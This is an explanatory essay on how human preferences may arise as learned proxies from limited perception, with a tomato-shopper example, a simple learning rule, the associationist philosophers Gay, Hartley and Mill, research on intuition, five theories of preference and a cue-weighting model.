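# How people form values from limited perception: learned proxies and the nature of preference

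## What it means to say that a preference is a learned proxy

People can rarely observe how good an option will turn out to be, so they judge it by things they can observe, such as its colour, price or brand. According to the learned-proxy account, human preferences are learned links between those observable things and some further good. In *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs* (2024), the economist Tom Cunningham gives a recent version in which people choose by judging value from incomplete evidence. British philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used the same basic idea to explain why people love money and approve of virtue.

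### The shopper and the tomatoes

A shopper wants tomatoes that taste good, but she cannot taste them before she pays. She can see their colour, feel their firmness and read the price. Over some weeks she finds that red tomatoes taste better than pale ones. She starts choosing red ones, and after a while she comes to like redness in a tomato, even when she is not going to eat it.

A shopper's preference is her comparative evaluation of the options, such as rating red tomatoes above pale ones. Preference can guide choice but differs from it, since she may prefer the red tomatoes and still buy pale ones because a neighbour asked her for them. A feature is any property of an option that a person can observe, such as colour, firmness, price or the name on the sticker. Taste is the target, the further good she is after. Redness is a cue when she uses it as evidence about taste, and a proxy when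 she likes or pursues it in place of the taste it has accompanied. Her performance is how well her choices secure the target, which here means how good the tomatoes she brings home taste.

She is in this position because of limited perception, which is the inability to observe every relevant property of an option, or to observe it without error. She cannot taste the tomato in the shop, and although she can see its colour, the lamps may make it look redder than it is.

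Something has final value for a person if she values it as an end, and not as a means to something else. Suppose a grower whom the shopper trusts tells her that this week's pale tomatoes taste exactly as good as the red ones. If redness mattered to her only as a cue to taste, she should now be indifferent between them. If she still wants the red ones, redness may have final value for her. But she may also not fully believe the grower, or she may choose the red ones out of habit, and an observer cannot tell which explanation is right from a single purchase.

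Tomatoes are an easy case because the shopper finds out how good they are by eating them. Cunningham points out that decisions generally lack an objective standard, unlike judgements of distance or weight. Nobody observes the true value of a career or a marriage. An observer can at most find that a person's decisions are inconsistent, and even that requires assumptions about which preferences are reasonable. Performance is therefore clearly defined only where someone can specify the target and measure it.

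### How a liking could build up

The simplest rule that would turn the shopper's dinners into a liking for redness is this:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here V is the value that she currently attaches to redness, r is how good the red tomato she has just eaten tasted, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast she learns. The term r − V is her surprise, the gap between what she got and what she expected. Each tomato moves V some fraction of the way across that gap. Let a be 0.2, let V start at 0, and let three red tomatoes in a row score 10 for taste:

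- After the first, V = 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2.
- After the second, V = 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6.
- After the third, V = 3.6 + 0.2 × (10 − 3.6) = 4.88.

The steps get smaller as the surprise does. After ten such tomatoes V is about 8.9, and it keeps rising towards 10. Suppose pale tomatoes score 2 each time and she keeps a separate V for paleness. Her preference for red over pale is the gap between the two stored numbers. After three tomatoes of each colour, the value for red is about 4.9 and the value for pale is just under 1, so the gap is about 3.9, although the real difference in taste is 8. Her preference can therefore keep strengthening for weeks while the tomatoes stay the same.

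The learning rate also determines how quickly the influence of past tomatoes fades. When a is 0.2, the latest tomato makes up 20 per cent of the estimate, the one before it 16 per cent, and the one before that 12.8 per cent. A higher rate lets her update her estimate faster when the world changes, but it also means that one bad tomato shifts the estimate more.

V is what learning researchers call a cached value, a stored estimate of how good something is that a person builds from past outcomes and uses without working out the consequences again. The shopper doesn't need to remember any particular dinner or know anything about ripening. But V leaves out why red tomatoes tasted good, which matters once that reason stops holding. If the grower switches to a variety that turns red well before it is ripe, red tomatoes might now score 2. Someone who reasoned from what she knew about ripening could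 change her mind on hearing about the switch, but V changes only when the shopper eats a red tomato. Starting from 4.88, it takes five disappointing tomatoes to fall below 3. Meanwhile, she keeps choosing red tomatoes even though redness is no longer a good proxy for taste.

The rule is simplified. It handles one feature at a time, but a real tomato is red, soft and expensive at once, and a learner has to work out which of these features to credit for the taste. The rule also takes r as given, and a large part of the argument is about where r comes from.

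### Three claims of rising strength

Someone could draw at least three conclusions from the shopper's case, and they differ a great deal in how much they assert.

The most modest version of the claim is that perception limits which features can enter an evaluation. The sugar inside a tomato can't affect a shopper's choice unless it shows up in something she can see, smell, feel or read. So if two tomatoes look, feel and cost the same, and she knows nothing else about them, she has no basis for preferring either, however different they taste. This version is hard to deny, but it leaves open why she likes the features she does perceive, since she could have been born liking red rather than learned to like it.

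The claim that intuitions of value are learned estimates of a target is stronger. An intuition is a quick judgement whose grounds the person cannot fully state. On this view, the shopper's attraction to one box is a guess about taste that she formed from past tomatoes, even if she cannot say what about the box attracted her. This is a factual claim that could be false, since the attraction might be inborn or come from advertisements that had nothing to do with taste. If it is true, shoppers who grew up where yellow tomatoes were the good ones should feel drawn to yellow.

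The strong version of the account holds that preferences are nothing but such estimates. The shopper's liking for red tomatoes would then be only a guess about their taste, and her attachments to her friends, her work and her honesty would also be only estimates. Anyone who knew which features she had encountered and which goods had come with them could in principle work out all her preferences.

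Most of the dispute concerns the strong version. A person can accept the other two claims and reject this one. She can grant that her sense of whom to trust is a trained guess and still insist that she values her friend for his own sake, on the grounds that learning explains how she came to care about him, not what she now cares about. The objection that a means can become an end has this form. Another problem is that whenever someone names a thing she wants for itself, a defender of the strong version can propose some further target that the thing must once have been evidence for. Without an independent way to identify the target, the strong version fits any choice and therefore can't explain why people make the choices they do.

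### Proxies from a lifetime and proxies from evolution

The shopper learned to like redness through the reward r, which came from the tomato's taste. She did not learn to like sweetness, or at least not in the same way. Any account on which people learn their preferences from reward has to start from something already rewarding.

Cunningham separates learned preferences, for things that a person has found to go along with value during her life, from evolved preferences, for things that went along with value over the history of the species. Among the evolved ones he counts the taste for sugar, the enjoyment of sex, fear of snakes and heights, and disgust at smells that signal infection. These persist even when people know that the reason for them is absent, so a snake behind glass is still frightening. His learned examples include the smell of coffee and the taste of wine, which he thinks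 people come to enjoy mainly because of the drugs that go with them. Chemotherapy patients can develop an aversion to whatever they ate during treatment, even though they know that the food did not make them ill.

New outcomes can in principle change a proxy that a person learned during her lifetime. If red tomatoes kept turning out bland, for instance, the shopper would slowly stop preferring them. An evolved proxy changes over generations, so it can remain poorly suited to a person's surroundings all her life. Many likings mix the two kinds. A coffee drinker, for example, learns to link the smell with the drug, but she did not learn to find the drug's effect pleasant.

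Whether a preference is a proxy also depends on whether we consider the person's target or the evolutionary one. The shopper's target is sweetness, but in evolutionary terms sweetness is itself a proxy for nourishment and ultimately for reproductive success. Similarly, a couple who enjoy sex and use contraception can fully meet their own target while doing badly by the evolutionary one. Cunningham warns against confusing these targets. Someone who consciously pursues sweet things can be entirely consistent and make no mistake by her own standards, even though sweetness is only correlated with what evolution selected for. The evolutionary history of her desire does not show that she is mistaken or that her goal is reproduction.

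The likings that start the learning are a problem for the strong version of the claim, because they are exceptions to it if "learned" means learned within a lifetime. A defender can extend the word to cover what the species has acquired through evolution, but then these likings are proxies for something that hardly anyone has in mind when choosing.

### Gay, Hartley and Mill

Philosophers had worked out most of these ideas well before anyone wrote down a learning rule. John Gay, born in 1699, taught briefly at Cambridge and spent most of his life as a country pastor (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*). His one well-known work, a dissertation on virtue, appeared in 1731 at the front of an English translation of William King's *An essay on the origin of evil*. Gay wanted to explain why people approve of benevolence without thinking about what they gain by it. Francis Hutcheson had attributed this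 to a moral sense, but Gay thought that association could explain it.

*John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* (Lustila, 2017) describes Gay's account of how people come to take pleasure in things. They first perceive, or imagine, that something is fit to promote their happiness, and so they attach pleasure to it. Then "those things and pleasure are so tied together and associated in our minds", as Gay puts it, that neither comes to mind without the other. People come to take pleasure in benevolence this way because everyone's happiness depends on other people. But Gay saw nothing specially moral in the process, and he used envy to illustrate it.

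Gay also held that people build principles of conduct out of past experience and use them as "resting places", where they can stop deliberating and decide quickly without going through every consideration each time. A resting place is close to a cached value. Lustila reports that Gay also saw a drawback, regarding such habitual knowledge as a kind of prejudice that people rarely examine and find difficult to root out. Gay thought these associations feel like instincts to the person who has them. If he was right, introspection is a poor guide to the origin of a preference, because the feeling that an approval is inborn is not evidence that it is inborn or that it was learned. Gay offered a plausible story about how approvals are learned, but showing that they are would have required a test.

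Gay's essay had an acknowledged influence on David Hartley, a physician who based a whole psychology on association in his *Observations on Man* (1749). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* compares the role of association in his system to that of gravitation in Newton's. Hartley tried to build up everything in the mind from simple sensations, which he took to be vibrations in the nerves. He divided the pleasures and pains that he called intellectual into six classes: imagination, ambition, self-interest, sympathy, theopathy (feeling directed towards God) and the moral sense. So Hartley, too, thought the moral sense was a product of association rather than inborn, and Romantic Circles identifies this as the conviction behind his physiology.

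Hartley added that acquired values reshape one another. A person who lives for ambition finds that it brings discontent along with satisfaction, and this pushes her towards calculating self-interest. Self-interest brings its own troubles and may give way to sympathy, which then changes what she counts as her interest. On this view, the target can change during a person's life, whereas the tomato rule assumes a fixed scale of taste. But the *Observations* offered much weaker evidence than Hartley aimed for. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen judged that the method would have required a complete study of the brain and nerves, at a time when nobody could make out even the outlines of one.

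The best-known example in this tradition is money. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill remarks that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth is that of the things it will buy. Yet many people desire it for itself. They often want to possess it more than to use it, and this desire keeps growing as their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill explains this by association, and says much the same of power and fame, except that these also bring some immediate pleasure. He extends the account to virtue, which people at first want only because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain. He does not consider these shifts from means to end a malfunction, because he thinks life would offer little happiness if means could not become sources of pleasure themselves.

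Mill needed the example for a larger argument, that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called the admission about money a "naked and glaring contradiction" of that argument. Mill had already answered that the miser desires money as a part of his happiness. This could mean that money has become one of the miser's ends, in which case it has final value for him and Moore has a point. It could also mean that the miser wants the pleasure of having money, in which case money is still a means, but to pleasure rather than to things he could buy. Mill suggests both readings within a few lines. He also says that habit can keep a person doing what he no longer desires at all. Mill thought that practised self-observation, together with observation of others, could settle such questions of fact, but this method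 is weak if, as Gay held, learned associations feel like instincts.

Mill's miser is a hard case for the simple learning rule. Suppose money has acquired a high V from years of buying things, and the miser then stops buying. If every coin he takes in counts as a trial with no reward, r is 0 and V shrinks by a fifth each time, so about a tenth of it is left after ten coins. If a coin he never spends does not count as a trial, V stays the same. Mill observed that the desire rises, but V does not rise in either case. To explain the miser, one has to add that possession itself has begun to supply r, and nothing in the rule would make this happen.

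## Accounts of intuition and theories of preference compared

A shopper who feels drawn to a red tomato without knowing why has both an intuition and a preference. Psychologists know a fair amount about how people acquire intuitions and when those intuitions go wrong. Economists and philosophers have several theories of what a preference is, but most don't explain where preferences come from. If the learned-proxy account is right, much of what psychologists have found about intuition should also apply to preference.

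### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who worked in both psychology and economics, thought that intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information contains the answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009) endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* because it makes intuition less mysterious. On this account, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill recognizes the illness in the same way that a small child recognizes a dog.

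The idea came from research on chess. Adriaan de Groot had shown in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly pick out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often do not consider the best ones. Simon and William Chase later estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight. A strong player needs about ten years of serious play to learn these patterns, which let her find a good move without calculating everything that might follow.

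Klein and his colleagues found something similar when they studied commanders of firefighting companies. A commander under time pressure usually thought of only one option, not the two they had expected him to compare. The option came to him through recognition, and he then deliberately ran it through in his mind to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw, he changed it, and he turned to the next most plausible option only if he could not fix the first.

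Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they did it. The researchers took them through particular incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So people can rely on a cue for years without being able to name it, and the shopper who cannot explain what draws her to one box of tomatoes may still have learned that preference.

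### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had spent much of his promoting the intuitions of experts. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

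A valid environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, a good player loses many hands, but her skill improves her chances over time. Picking individual stocks is different, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible, so more experience would not have helped the experts.

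Misleading feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. Robin Hogarth calls environments that give such feedback "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. The shopper faces a mild version of this problem, because if she only buys red tomatoes, she will not find out that the pale ones have improved.

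People have intuitions even where they have learned no valid cues. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, people are told that a graduating student could read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her grade average. Most immediately think of an average about as impressive as the early reading, though the link between the two is much too weak to justify this. They have answered an easier question (how precocious was she?) in place of the hard one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. This complicates the learned-proxy account, because it means people can use one thing as a stand-in for something unobserved without having learned that the two go together. A shopper might judge a tomato's taste by its looks simply because looks are easier to judge. Kahneman and Klein also report that baseball scouts gave too much weight to a player's appearance, even though they had ample opportunity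 to learn what makes a good player.

People's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and had a powerful sense of getting to know each one. The feeling persisted even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. People tend to feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment it concerns and the person's history of learning in that environment.

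Even a person who has learned useful cues may apply them inconsistently. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then estimated the weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and made the diagnoses again with formulas that used those weights. The formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on. Kahneman and Klein think that only inconsistency can explain this, since the formulas contained no information that the clinicians lacked. If preferences work in the same way, a person's individual choices will be a noisier guide to her target than the links she has learned.

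### Judging from few cues

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a higher opinion of intuition. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, he defines it as a feeling that is based on long experience, comes to mind quickly and has reasons the person is unaware of. He borrows the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz's idea of unconscious inference, according to which people cannot perceive the world directly and have to work it out from cues.

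Gigerenzer argues that a few cues are often enough. A baseball fielder running to catch a high ball keeps his eyes on it and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, which brings him to where the ball comes down. He does not calculate its path, and he can ignore its speed, its spin and the wind. Most fielders use this rule without being fully aware of it, but a coach who knows it can teach it to a beginner as an explicit instruction.

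Gigerenzer also recommends that experienced people take the first option that comes to mind. Johnson and Raab showed experienced handball players short scenes from top games, froze the picture and asked what they would do. The players could then study the frozen picture for longer and change their answer. Their first answer was usually better than the one they reached after reflection, and better options tended to come to mind earlier. Experienced golfers also putted better under a short time limit than with unlimited time, while novices did better when they could take longer.

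These results are good evidence for quick judgement in sports, where players get thousands of attempts and see almost at once how each one turned out. Sports meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. The results do not show that a first impression is best when someone chooses a house. Gigerenzer accepts that intuitions are specific to a domain and remarks that a tennis professional's feel for a forehand will not help her invest money.

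He blames the low reputation of intuition on experiments that gave students unfamiliar tasks. Part of this dispute is about what the word "intuition" means. He doesn't count a guess about the early reader's grades as an intuition, because it isn't based on long experience, whereas Kahneman and Klein do. The other part is a factual question about how many everyday evaluations rest on experience with good feedback. People get quick feedback on food several times a day, but few choose a career or a spouse often enough to learn much from the results.

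### Moral intuition

Judgements of right and wrong can also come quickly and without stated grounds. Some researchers attribute them to automatic responses triggered by a situation. Railton (2014) argues against this view in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, citing neuroscience research indicating that the affective system, which produces feelings of good and bad, learns flexibly. In a talk abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he adds that foraging animals build models of their surroundings that include expectations about both what will happen and how good it will be. He thinks people can acquire moral intuitions through the same general kind of learning, which attunes them to the situations they live in.

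His main example is a fictional defence lawyer. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) retells her story. She presents strong evidence in her usual detached style but senses that she is not reaching the jury. The feeling grows until she drops the style, speaks from conviction and wins the case. Her experience had taught her something about juries that she could not at first put into words.

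Railton similarly defends people's reactions to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In the story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, using several forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemn them and then struggle to say why, which can make the condemnation look foolish. Railton replies that the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship, and that people may be responding to this risk even if they can't name it.

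Greene agrees that people learn many of their moral intuitions, and he has moved away from his earlier suggestion that an inborn moral response explains some of them. But he thinks learning needs good data and a good trainer. Good data are cases that resemble the ones a person will face later. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean but fail at ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer is any source of feedback that fits the values of whoever judges the result. A fishing instructor has to know whether his pupils want fish that taste good or fish that are a challenge to land. Kahneman and Klein's conditions cover the data and the feedback, but in most of their examples everyone already agrees on what counts as success.

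Greene uses a distinction from computer science to explain how good learning can still lead to bad judgements. A model-free learner attaches value directly to an action in a given setting, and so acts on cached values like the shopper's stored value for redness. A model-based learner works out an action's value from its likely results, using what it knows about what leads to what. A model-free rat that once found cheese by turning right out of a red room feels an urge to turn right there. A model-based rat has a mental map of the maze, so it can take another route when an experimenter moves the cheese.

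The two kinds of learner also react differently when their needs change. Experimenters trained a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it lost interest and then returned it to the lever. Under some conditions it resumed pressing, although it no longer wanted the food. Greene imagines a philosophical rat explaining that it presses out of duty, and he suspects that people sometimes mistake an old habit of feeling for a moral insight in the same way. Long practice can also make an evaluation harder to correct. Greene cites evidence that heavily trained rats are slower than lightly trained ones to give up a food that has begun to make them ill.

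Greene and Railton disagree mostly about emphasis. Railton wrote that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic", and that biased experience will produce biased responses. Greene accepts that people form intuitions flexibly, from a wide range of experience, but he stresses that an intuition is inflexible at the moment of use. A person can overrule her horror at an act, but she can't make the horror disappear. Cunningham's encapsulated inference, an automatic judgement that cannot use the person's conscious knowledge, involves a similar limit.

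Greene's main human example is the footbridge case. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path, killing him. People in many cultures think that pushing him is worse than hitting a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead of five. Greene thinks that they recoil from pushing him because they have learned, from their own lives and from other people, that violence has bad consequences. In the footbridge case, violence has the best available consequences by stipulation, which is the opposite of what they have learned. Greene concludes that people cannot rely on the feeling in this case.

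In Railton's counterexample, someone on a bus saves himself and the other passengers by pushing an innocent person into a terrorist with a bomb. Most of the people Railton asked approved, even though the push kills the innocent person. This suggests that moral feelings respond to more than the violence of the act, though his surveys were informal. Greene answers that people may feel much the same aversion here as in the footbridge case but find it easier to override.

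A more basic difficulty is that the footbridge feeling is an error only if it was a stand-in for good consequences. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences will think the feeling is right. Greene grants that his own position also rests on bare claims of value, such as that happiness is good. He replies that these claims concern broad goals, whereas the footbridge feeling attaches to a type of action. The two do differ in form, but that does not show that only consequences matter.

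Greene worries that in real moral disputes, people's intuitions come from an unreliable source, the approval of their own group. From it they learn not to lie to or steal from the group's members, but they also learn the group's views on abortion or climate change. He therefore trusts moral intuition within groups more than between them. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* reaches the related conclusion that even if people learn their moral intuitions through sophisticated processes, philosophers who appeal to those intuitions still owe some reason to trust them. Greene also argues that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. But if one shopper prefers red tomatoes and another prefers yellow ones, it may be that neither is wrong.

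### Five theories of preference

Whether a preference can be wrong depends partly on what the word means. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how far AI systems should follow human preferences, distinguishes three meanings: being disposed to choose an option, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. Someone who likes red tomatoes more but buys pale ones because her neighbour asked for them is disposed to choose pale, and may well judge pale the better purchase today.

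#### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. If the shopper takes red tomatoes when she could have had pale ones at the same price, she reveals a preference for red. If her choices are consistent in certain ways, an economist can describe them with a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the one she picks always has the highest number.

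Real people are less steady than this, so many models add noise. In a common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If red has a utility of 8, pale has a utility of 6 and β is 1, the shopper picks red about 88 per cent of the time. If β is 0, she picks at random. The noise allows for occasional slips, but not for a consistent error such as overrating anything with an expensive label.

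Choices are easy to record, but many different preferences can fit the same record. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, or she may value only that exact sequence of purchases. The second explanation is absurd, but her choices don't rule it out. Choices can also hide what a person thinks is best. Most of the managers Gigerenzer asked at large corporations admitted that they sometimes recommend an option they consider second-best for the company because it is safer for their own careers. Samuelson did not claim that his theory revealed what is good for people. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, quotes his warning that it had no bearing on welfare economics, except that it exposed a confusion in the older theory.

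#### Total comparative evaluation

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that a preference is a state of mind that helps explain choice. He defines it as a total comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything the person thinks matters, including her duties and other people's needs. By this definition, the shopper who buys pale tomatoes for her neighbour prefers to buy them, because her evaluation includes the neighbour's request.

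Hausman also holds that no one can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. If the shopper takes a box of pale tomatoes because she thinks they are a sweet yellow variety, her choice shows that she mistook what was in the box, not that she likes pale tomatoes. His definition fits the modest claim that perception limits what people can evaluate, and it allows, but doesn't require, many evaluations to rest on learned cues. A person can also count a promise as a reason, even if keeping promises has never benefited her.

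#### Motivating properties

In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List derive a person's preferences from whichever properties of the options motivate her. She prefers one option to another when its motivating properties outweigh the other's. Her way of weighing combinations of properties stays fixed, and her preferences change when the set of properties that motivate her changes.

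Suppose that only redness and cheapness motivate the shopper, and that redness outweighs cheapness. She will prefer an expensive red tomato to a cheap pale one. If she then begins to care whether tomatoes are local, M gains a property, and she may prefer a cheap, pale, local tomato to the expensive red one. She is indifferent between two options with the same motivating properties, however else they differ. Her preference between two options also stays the same if she starts to care about a property that neither has.

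The formal theory does not decide between the learned-proxy account and its critics. A defender of the account could treat M as a list of the cues that a person has learned, but the theory works equally well if a property motivates her for its own sake.

#### Constructed preference

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when they have to answer or choose. They found, for example, that many people choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. If people were looking up a stored ranking, they should rank the gambles the same way both times.

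Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one way this construction could work. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may fail. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and moving to a secure one with no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. For familiar decisions, a person may skip these steps and act on a stored result.

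They also doubt that every value can be reduced to observable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, a person has to work out what someone else was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. A link between a visible feature and a past reward would not be enough to make that judgment, so a learned-proxy account that covers helpfulness needs a learner who can reason about other people's goals.

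#### Discovered preference

The economist Charles Plott, in his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), assumes that people have stable preferences but do not always act on them at first. Their choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive and erratic. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices come to reflect those preferences.

Plott's hypothesis and the learned-proxy account both imply that choices settle with experience, but they differ over whether experience also affects which preference a person ends up with. If the shopper is discovering an existing preference, then with enough practice she should arrive at the same one whichever tomatoes she tried first. If she is learning a proxy, growing up where the best tomatoes are yellow should leave her with a different preference.

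### How a preference could be mistaken

An observer can check a chess player's intuition by seeing whether her move helps her win. Cunningham notes that games are informative about judgement because the players all want essentially the same thing. The check is less exact in firefighting, where researchers usually identify expert commanders by asking their colleagues, who consider how far a fire spread and how much damage it did. Those colleagues still agree that a fire should not spread. With a preference, the aim itself may be in question. Someone can show the shopper that the pale tomatoes are sweeter, but tasting them cannot show her that she ought to want sweetness.

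A preference must therefore serve a target to be wrong in the way that a chess intuition can be. On the strong version of the learned-proxy account, every preference could be wrong in this way.

Revealed preference leaves the least room for error. An observer can find the shopper's choices inconsistent, or treat an odd choice as noise, but no consistent pattern of choices is a mistake. On Hausman's theory, she can go wrong by having false beliefs about the options or by reasoning badly from true ones. In Dietrich and List's formal theory, she can misjudge which properties an option has, but no set of motivating properties is more correct than another. If she constructs her preference when asked, she has no earlier preference to misreport, but she can construct it badly, for instance by overlooking something she cares about because the question did not bring it to mind. In Plott's hypothesis,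 her choices can fail to match her underlying preference.

Edelman suggests a way to tell whether a person does something to serve a further goal. He distinguishes instrumental judgements, such as deciding to watch the road so as not to crash, from constitutive judgements, such as deciding that honesty is part of a good friendship. An interviewer can ask the person to imagine that the action no longer brings its benefits. A driver who learned that watching the road made no difference would happily look at something else. Edelman looks for colleagues who are excited about the same long-term trends as he is, and says he would keep doing so even if it didn't make his teams last longer.

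Edelman thinks people can be wrong in both kinds of judgement but revise them differently. They give up an instrumental policy when its disadvantages turn out to outweigh its advantages, and a constitutive one only when they come to believe they misread the overall pattern. So a value can be corrected even if it serves no further goal. The interview's weakness is that it relies on people knowing how they would react. Edelman offers no systematic evidence that they do, and Cunningham expects them to answer such hypothetical questions poorly because they have little insight into what drives their judgements.

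### Five tests

Watching what people do when their circumstances actually change avoids some of this difficulty. Five changes help to separate the theories:

1. Discredited cue: a grower whom the shopper trusts tells her that redness no longer says anything about taste.
2. Better perception: the shop lets her taste a slice before she buys.
3. Changed needs: she wants sour tomatoes for a chutney and has no use for sweet ones.
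4. Reversed link: red tomatoes begin to taste worse than pale ones, and she eats enough of both to find out.
5. New feature: she sees striped tomatoes for the first time and has had no chance to learn what stripes go with.

Under the learned-proxy account, a person's liking for redness would survive the grower's news if she has cached a value for redness, but not if she works out the value from what she knows. A liking that survives the news therefore does not by itself refute the account. It becomes a serious problem for the strong version if it also survives her eating many bland red tomatoes and she has no other reason to like red.

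People may like a new feature, such as stripes, at first sight because it resembles something familiar or because evolution gave them a taste for bold patterns. A liking therefore counts against learning within a lifetime only if researchers can rule out resemblance to anything the person already knows. To count against the wider version of the account, it must also lack any plausible evolutionary target.

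Most of the predictions below are inferences from the theorists' definitions, because the theorists did not set out to answer these five questions. The intuition row is about a judgement of fact, such as how a tomato will taste, and the other rows are about preferences.

| Theory | Discredited cue | Better perception | Changed needs | Reversed link | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy, cached value | Liking persists, then fades with new outcomes | Cue keeps some pull at first, even when she can taste | Liking persists until new outcomes reward her less | Old preference persists, then reverses | No preference, unless the feature resembles a familiar one |
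| Learned proxy, value worked out from knowledge | Liking falls once she believes the news | Cue stops mattering once she can observe the target | Liking changes at once with the value of the target | Preference reverses once she knows of the change | No preference, unless her knowledge suggests what the feature goes with |
| Intuition as recognition (Simon; Kahneman and Klein) | Hunch persists, but she can overrule it | Hunches improve with practice on the better cues | Hunch stays the same, but she uses it differently | Hunch misleads her until clear feedback retrains it | No skilled hunch, though an easier question may supply a guess |
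| Revealed preference | No prediction: any consistent choice fits | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No known preference until she chooses |
| Total comparative evaluation (Hausman) | Preference disappears if taste was her only reason | Preference changes if she learns something that matters to her | Preference changes with what she takes to matter | Preference reverses once she believes it, if taste was her reason | She can form a preference by reasoning, without a learning history |
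| Motivating properties (Dietrich and List) | Preference persists as long as redness motivates her | Preference changes if taste begins to motivate her, or if she corrects a misperception | Preference changes if different properties motivate her | Preference persists as long as redness, and not taste, motivates her | Feature matters only if it motivates her |
| Constructed preference (Slovic and Lichtenstein) | Cue may still count if the question draws attention to it | Wording matters less when one option is plainly better | Preference follows the needs she has in mind when asked | Preference follows the evidence that comes to mind | She forms a preference on the spot, and wording easily sways it |
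| Discovered preference (Plott) | She learns to ignore the cue with practice | Choices come closer to her underlying preference | No prediction about the change itself, but choices adjust with practice | She makes errors at first and then corrects them | Choices are erratic at first and then settle |

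## Models of judging value from cues

The learning rule for the tomatoes tracks one feature at a time, but a shopper usually has several pieces of evidence, some more reliable than others. The standard statistical method for combining them is to weight each piece by its precision. So the less precisely a person perceives the target itself, the more she should rely on cues.

### Why poor perception favours cues

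Let v be a tomato's tastiness, in points above or below the average tomato. Across tomatoes, v is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, so a typical tomato is about 10 points from average. The shopper gets two readings of v. Pressing the tomato gives her v plus an error with variance 400, and looking at its colour gives her v plus an independent error with variance 100. Both errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0. Her reading from touch is typically off by about 20 points, twice the typical difference between a tomato and the average.

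Precision is 1 divided by the variance. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average of the two readings and the prior mean, which is what she would guess with no evidence at all. Each weight is proportional to the precision:

- touch: 1/400 = 0.0025
- colour: 1/100 = 0.01
- prior mean: 1/100 = 0.01

These add up to 0.0225. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.11 for touch, 0.44 for colour and 0.44 for the prior mean. A tomato that feels 10 points better than average and looks 20 points better is therefore estimated to be 0.11 × 10 + 0.44 × 20, or about 10, points above average.

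An expert's touch might have an error variance of only 25. Her precision for touch is then 0.04 and the total is 0.06, so touch gets a weight of 0.67, while colour and the prior mean fall to 0.17 each. Colour is as reliable a cue for her as for the novice, and it gets less weight only because her touch is more precise. Looking at the colour cuts the variance of the novice's error from 80 to 44, but the expert's only from 20 to 17.

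Suppose the shop starts to dye its tomatoes, so that redness is no longer related to taste. If a tomato feels average but looks 20 points redder than average, a novice who keeps her old weights will overrate it by 0.44 × 20, or 8.9 points, and an expert who keeps hers will overrate it by 3.3. The loss is largest for the people who had gained most from the cue. If the dyed tomatoes vary in redness as much as the natural ones did, the novice's average squared error rises to about 123, which is worse than the 100 she would get by ignoring both readings and assuming that every tomato is average.

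The calculation treats the error variances as fixed, but according to theories of efficient coding, the brain also adjusts how precisely it perceives different values. The calculation also assumes that the shopper's weights match the real variances, which she can only have learned from experience.

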